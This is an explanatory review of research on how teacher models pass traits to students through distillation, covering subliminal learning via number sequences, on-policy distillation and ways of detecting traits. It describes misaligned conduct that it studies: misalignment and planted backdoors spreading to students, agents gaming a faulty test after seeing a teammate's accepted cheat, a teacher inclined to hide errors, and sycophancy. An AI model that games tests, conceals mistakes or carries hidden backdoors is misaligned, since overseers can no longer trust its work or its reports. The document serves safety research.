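An older model may pass on its faults as well as its good judgement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was easy to see. Over several generations, its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The main cause was that a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour answers with such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks reusing model-written answers as training data helped reinforce it. The company found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

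Once a developer notices a habit like this, they can search the training text for it and delete the examples, as OpenAI did, but other traits leave no obvious signs in the text to search for.

### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In their main experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything related to owls and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Traits also passed through code and reasoning traces, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment.

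Cloud's group explained this with a theorem: if teacher and student share a starting model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026).

A simplified calculation shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about J·d, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of Jᵀ·J·d. The dot product of this step and d is proportional to |J·d|², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. This isn't guaranteed if the two models started from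 different weights, because the same change in output may require different changes in weights.

In practice, a shared start matters a great deal but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no such preference, by the probability it gave to naming that animal. The last column is the median rise among the students that beat every control:

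| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Fewer than 5% of students would normally beat every control by chance, so the effect in the last row is real, though tiny. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

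Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, the new sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer, so the numbers themselves accounted for much of the effect. In a second family of models, they produced only 5–36%, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must have mattered more.

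### What the student learns from the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a single direction in its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text as it processes it. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it favour cats.

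Blank's group told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats and measured how this shifted its activations on unrelated prompts:

v(teacher) = average of [ activations when told to love cats − activations with a neutral instruction ]

They then fine-tuned another copy on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences and measured what training had changed:

v(student) = average of [ activations after training − activations before training ]

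During training, the student's shift came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. This hardly happened with a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. When the researchers undid the student's change along the learned direction, more than half of its preference for cats disappeared. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students picked up almost none of that preference.

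The direction makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the direction, and in doing so it also comes to favour cats. This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested, including raccoons and frogs, adding the teacher's direction to an untrained model never produced a preference for them, and students didn't learn one from numbers either.

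The conditions for subliminal learning are in dispute. Blank and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added weights with an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. Tang's group produced it without either condition, though in a much smaller model. Blank's group also acknowledges that one direction doesn't account for the whole effect.

### When the teacher supplies only probabilities

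On-policy distillation removes the teacher's text from training. Tang's group tested whether this stops the teacher's traits from passing to the student. Students continued the openings of ordinary documents, and a program discarded any text that contained the animal's name or related words. The teacher contributed only its next-token probabilities.

In the main comparisons, every student still picked up the preference, giving the animal more probability than its control did. Sharing a starting model with the teacher did not consistently strengthen the effect. Across a wider range of models, including two generations of Qwen, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In one test, a few hundred student-written passages, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. For a separately pre-trained successor, token scores may therefore be a bigger risk than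 number sequences.

Much of this transfer happens because the loss compares whole sets of probabilities, not just those of the tokens the student wrote. A teacher that favours bears raises the probability of "bear" wherever an animal could come next, and the student learns this even if it wrote something else. In a version that compared only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the loss, and between two models of different sizes it almost vanished. But a developer has to know about a trait before leaving its words out, and this method is hard to apply to a trait like a tendency to hide mistakes, which isn't tied to a short list of words.

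Two other results matter when an older model teaches its successor. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. The strength of a teacher's preference also did not fully predict how much it passed on. When the documents used to train the teacher stated the preference at the beginning instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less.

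A fondness for bears is harmless. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared the same routes using a more serious trait. They fine-tuned an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the aligned model. The teachers gave coherent but harmful answers to 83.3% of test requests, and the student did so 6.7% of the time before training. These were the rates afterwards:

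| Training method | Trained on everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Static, teacher's text only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Static, with the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The researchers removed harmful answers from the teacher's replies to the everyday requests before using them for the static methods. On-policy training passed on more of the fault than training on the filtered text did. On mathematics, where the teacher had little opportunity to give bad advice, the two kinds of training passed on about the same amount.

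Filtering the student's text didn't help either. Askin's group had another model discard the student's harmful answers before each update, which removed 15–20% of them, and the student became just as misaligned.

The employee's request shows why. Suppose the student has written "Let's word this" and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "clearly" and 0.4 for "carefully". A teacher that tends to hide errors gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the student writes "clearly", the token's score is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes the student less likely to write it again. A filter would find nothing wrong with the sentence and would keep it, because the teacher's fault is in the score, which the filter doesn't check.

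Askin's group separated the two influences more directly. In one test, the text consisted of the official solutions to the mathematics problems, which neither model had written. When a misaligned teacher supplied the probabilities for these solutions, the student's rate of harmful answers still rose to 21.8%. In another test, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student using two misaligned teachers, pairing each with its own text and with the other's. Switching the source of the text changed the student's rate of harmful answers by 1 to 4 percentage points, while switching the teacher changed it by 35 to 40.

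This transfer can also help the developer. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back to nearly their original behaviour by all three methods. It could do so even when scoring the harmful examples used to corrupt the student. However, all of these students began as copies of their teacher's starting model, so a separately trained successor might be less affected by either the harm or the repair.

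In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour deliberately planted and hidden in a teacher can also pass to the student through on-policy distillation.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to identify an unknown trait from the student's weights. They have one teacher write several datasets, each on a different task. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how the weights change. The skills learned should vary between datasets, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in every weight change.

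The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 2, 2, 8 and 8 units towards some skill, and by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 towards the trait. The average update points mostly at the skill, by 5 to 1. The variances are 9 and 0.01, so after division the skill gets 0.56 and the trait gets 100. (The full calculation also allows for directions that vary together.)

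The developer can then amplify the direction until the model mentions the trait in unrelated answers, and remove the direction once they have identified the trait. The method recovered and suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. However, it always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It would also have difficulty separating a fault from a real skill that appears equally in every dataset. An older model's honesty might be just as consistent as its faults, so a developer would have to work out what the direction represents before removing it.

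### When the student kept its own style

On-policy training doesn't pass on all of a teacher's traits. In their controlled comparison, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student later answered in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly answered in English. With the other three combinations of text and KL direction, nearly all of the students' answers were in Spanish.

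This is probably because the first few words of a response usually determine its language. Once the student has begun in English, even a teacher told to use Spanish will probably continue in English, so it will hardly penalise the next English word. Reverse KL also does little to push the student towards a Spanish opening, because the student almost never writes one.

Askin's group also used student-written text and reverse KL, but in their case the harm did pass to the student. Bad advice uses much the same words as good advice, so the student already gives the teacher's preferred words a reasonable probability, and each score can move it a little. If this explanation is right, on-policy training with reverse KL keeps out habits that are foreign to the student, good or bad, and would help least with faults the student is already slightly inclined towards.

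### Unfinished answers

A teacher can also fail to correct a fault because it has the same fault. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 2 billion. On questions about charts, the teacher finished 99% of its answers within the length limit, and on-policy training worked about as well as static training. On geometry problems, the teacher finished only 78%.

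The static students trained only on the teacher's correct answers, which were necessarily finished. With 900 geometry problems, they finished 76% of their test answers and got 48.1% right, compared with 63% and 40.2% for the on-policy students. Most of the gap in accuracy came from problems that only one of the two methods finished.

The on-policy students tended to leave the same problems unfinished as their teacher. On-policy training cut the student's completion rate from 35% to 20% on problems the teacher left unfinished, but raised it from 73% to 75% on the others. This was hard to see in the overall completion rate, since even the untrained student finished only 65% of problems. When the researchers started on-policy training from a student trained by static distillation, its overall completion rate fell from 76% to 62%, so the student lost a good habit it had already learned.

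When Yang's group had the teacher continue the student's unfinished solutions, it rarely reached a conclusion, even with the correct answer in its prompt. The group leaves open whether this causes the students' failures or only accompanies them. Removing unfinished answers from the static data, while keeping finished ones whether right or wrong, recovered much of the advantage. Ordinary on-policy training has no equivalent filter, because the student learns from whatever the teacher would do next.

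### Giving way to every objection

Teaching by conversation adds the risk that a student trained to accept correction will become sycophantic, agreeing with people whether or not they are right. Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

The method gives some reason for concern because the teacher comments only on wrong answers. During training, an objection therefore always means that the student has made a mistake and should change its answer, so the student gets no practice at defending a correct one.

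Real users are less reliable. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users object to 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Users would then make 8 mistaken objections and 12 justified ones, so a model that accepted every objection would be wrong 40% of the time it did so. The employee might object that her manager hates being bothered with details, and a student trained only on justified objections could take this as a correction and put the error back in the appendix.

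A developer could mix mistaken objections into the training conversations and reward the student for keeping a correct answer. This is straightforward in mathematics. On a moral question, the developer would first have to decide which objections were mistaken, and might get this wrong if they relied on an older model with poor judgement.

### Copying what others get away with

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from what they see in a conversation or shared record, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. He told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. In teams using one OpenAI model, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of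 those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

These agents were peers rather than teacher and student, and their weights never changed. Some of the copying may also have had little to do with approval, since a teammate's cheat showed the others how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Still, the results suggest that a bad example in a conversation can be harmful even when it is rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. A student could similarly pick up a cover-up from a dialogue in which the teacher objects to it, because the dialogue still shows the cover-up.

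Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. Training on the transcripts could make the effect last, but Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set would cause lasting misalignment. A developer who trains on recorded lessons can at least remove the student's rejected drafts first, though this also removes some examples of recovery.
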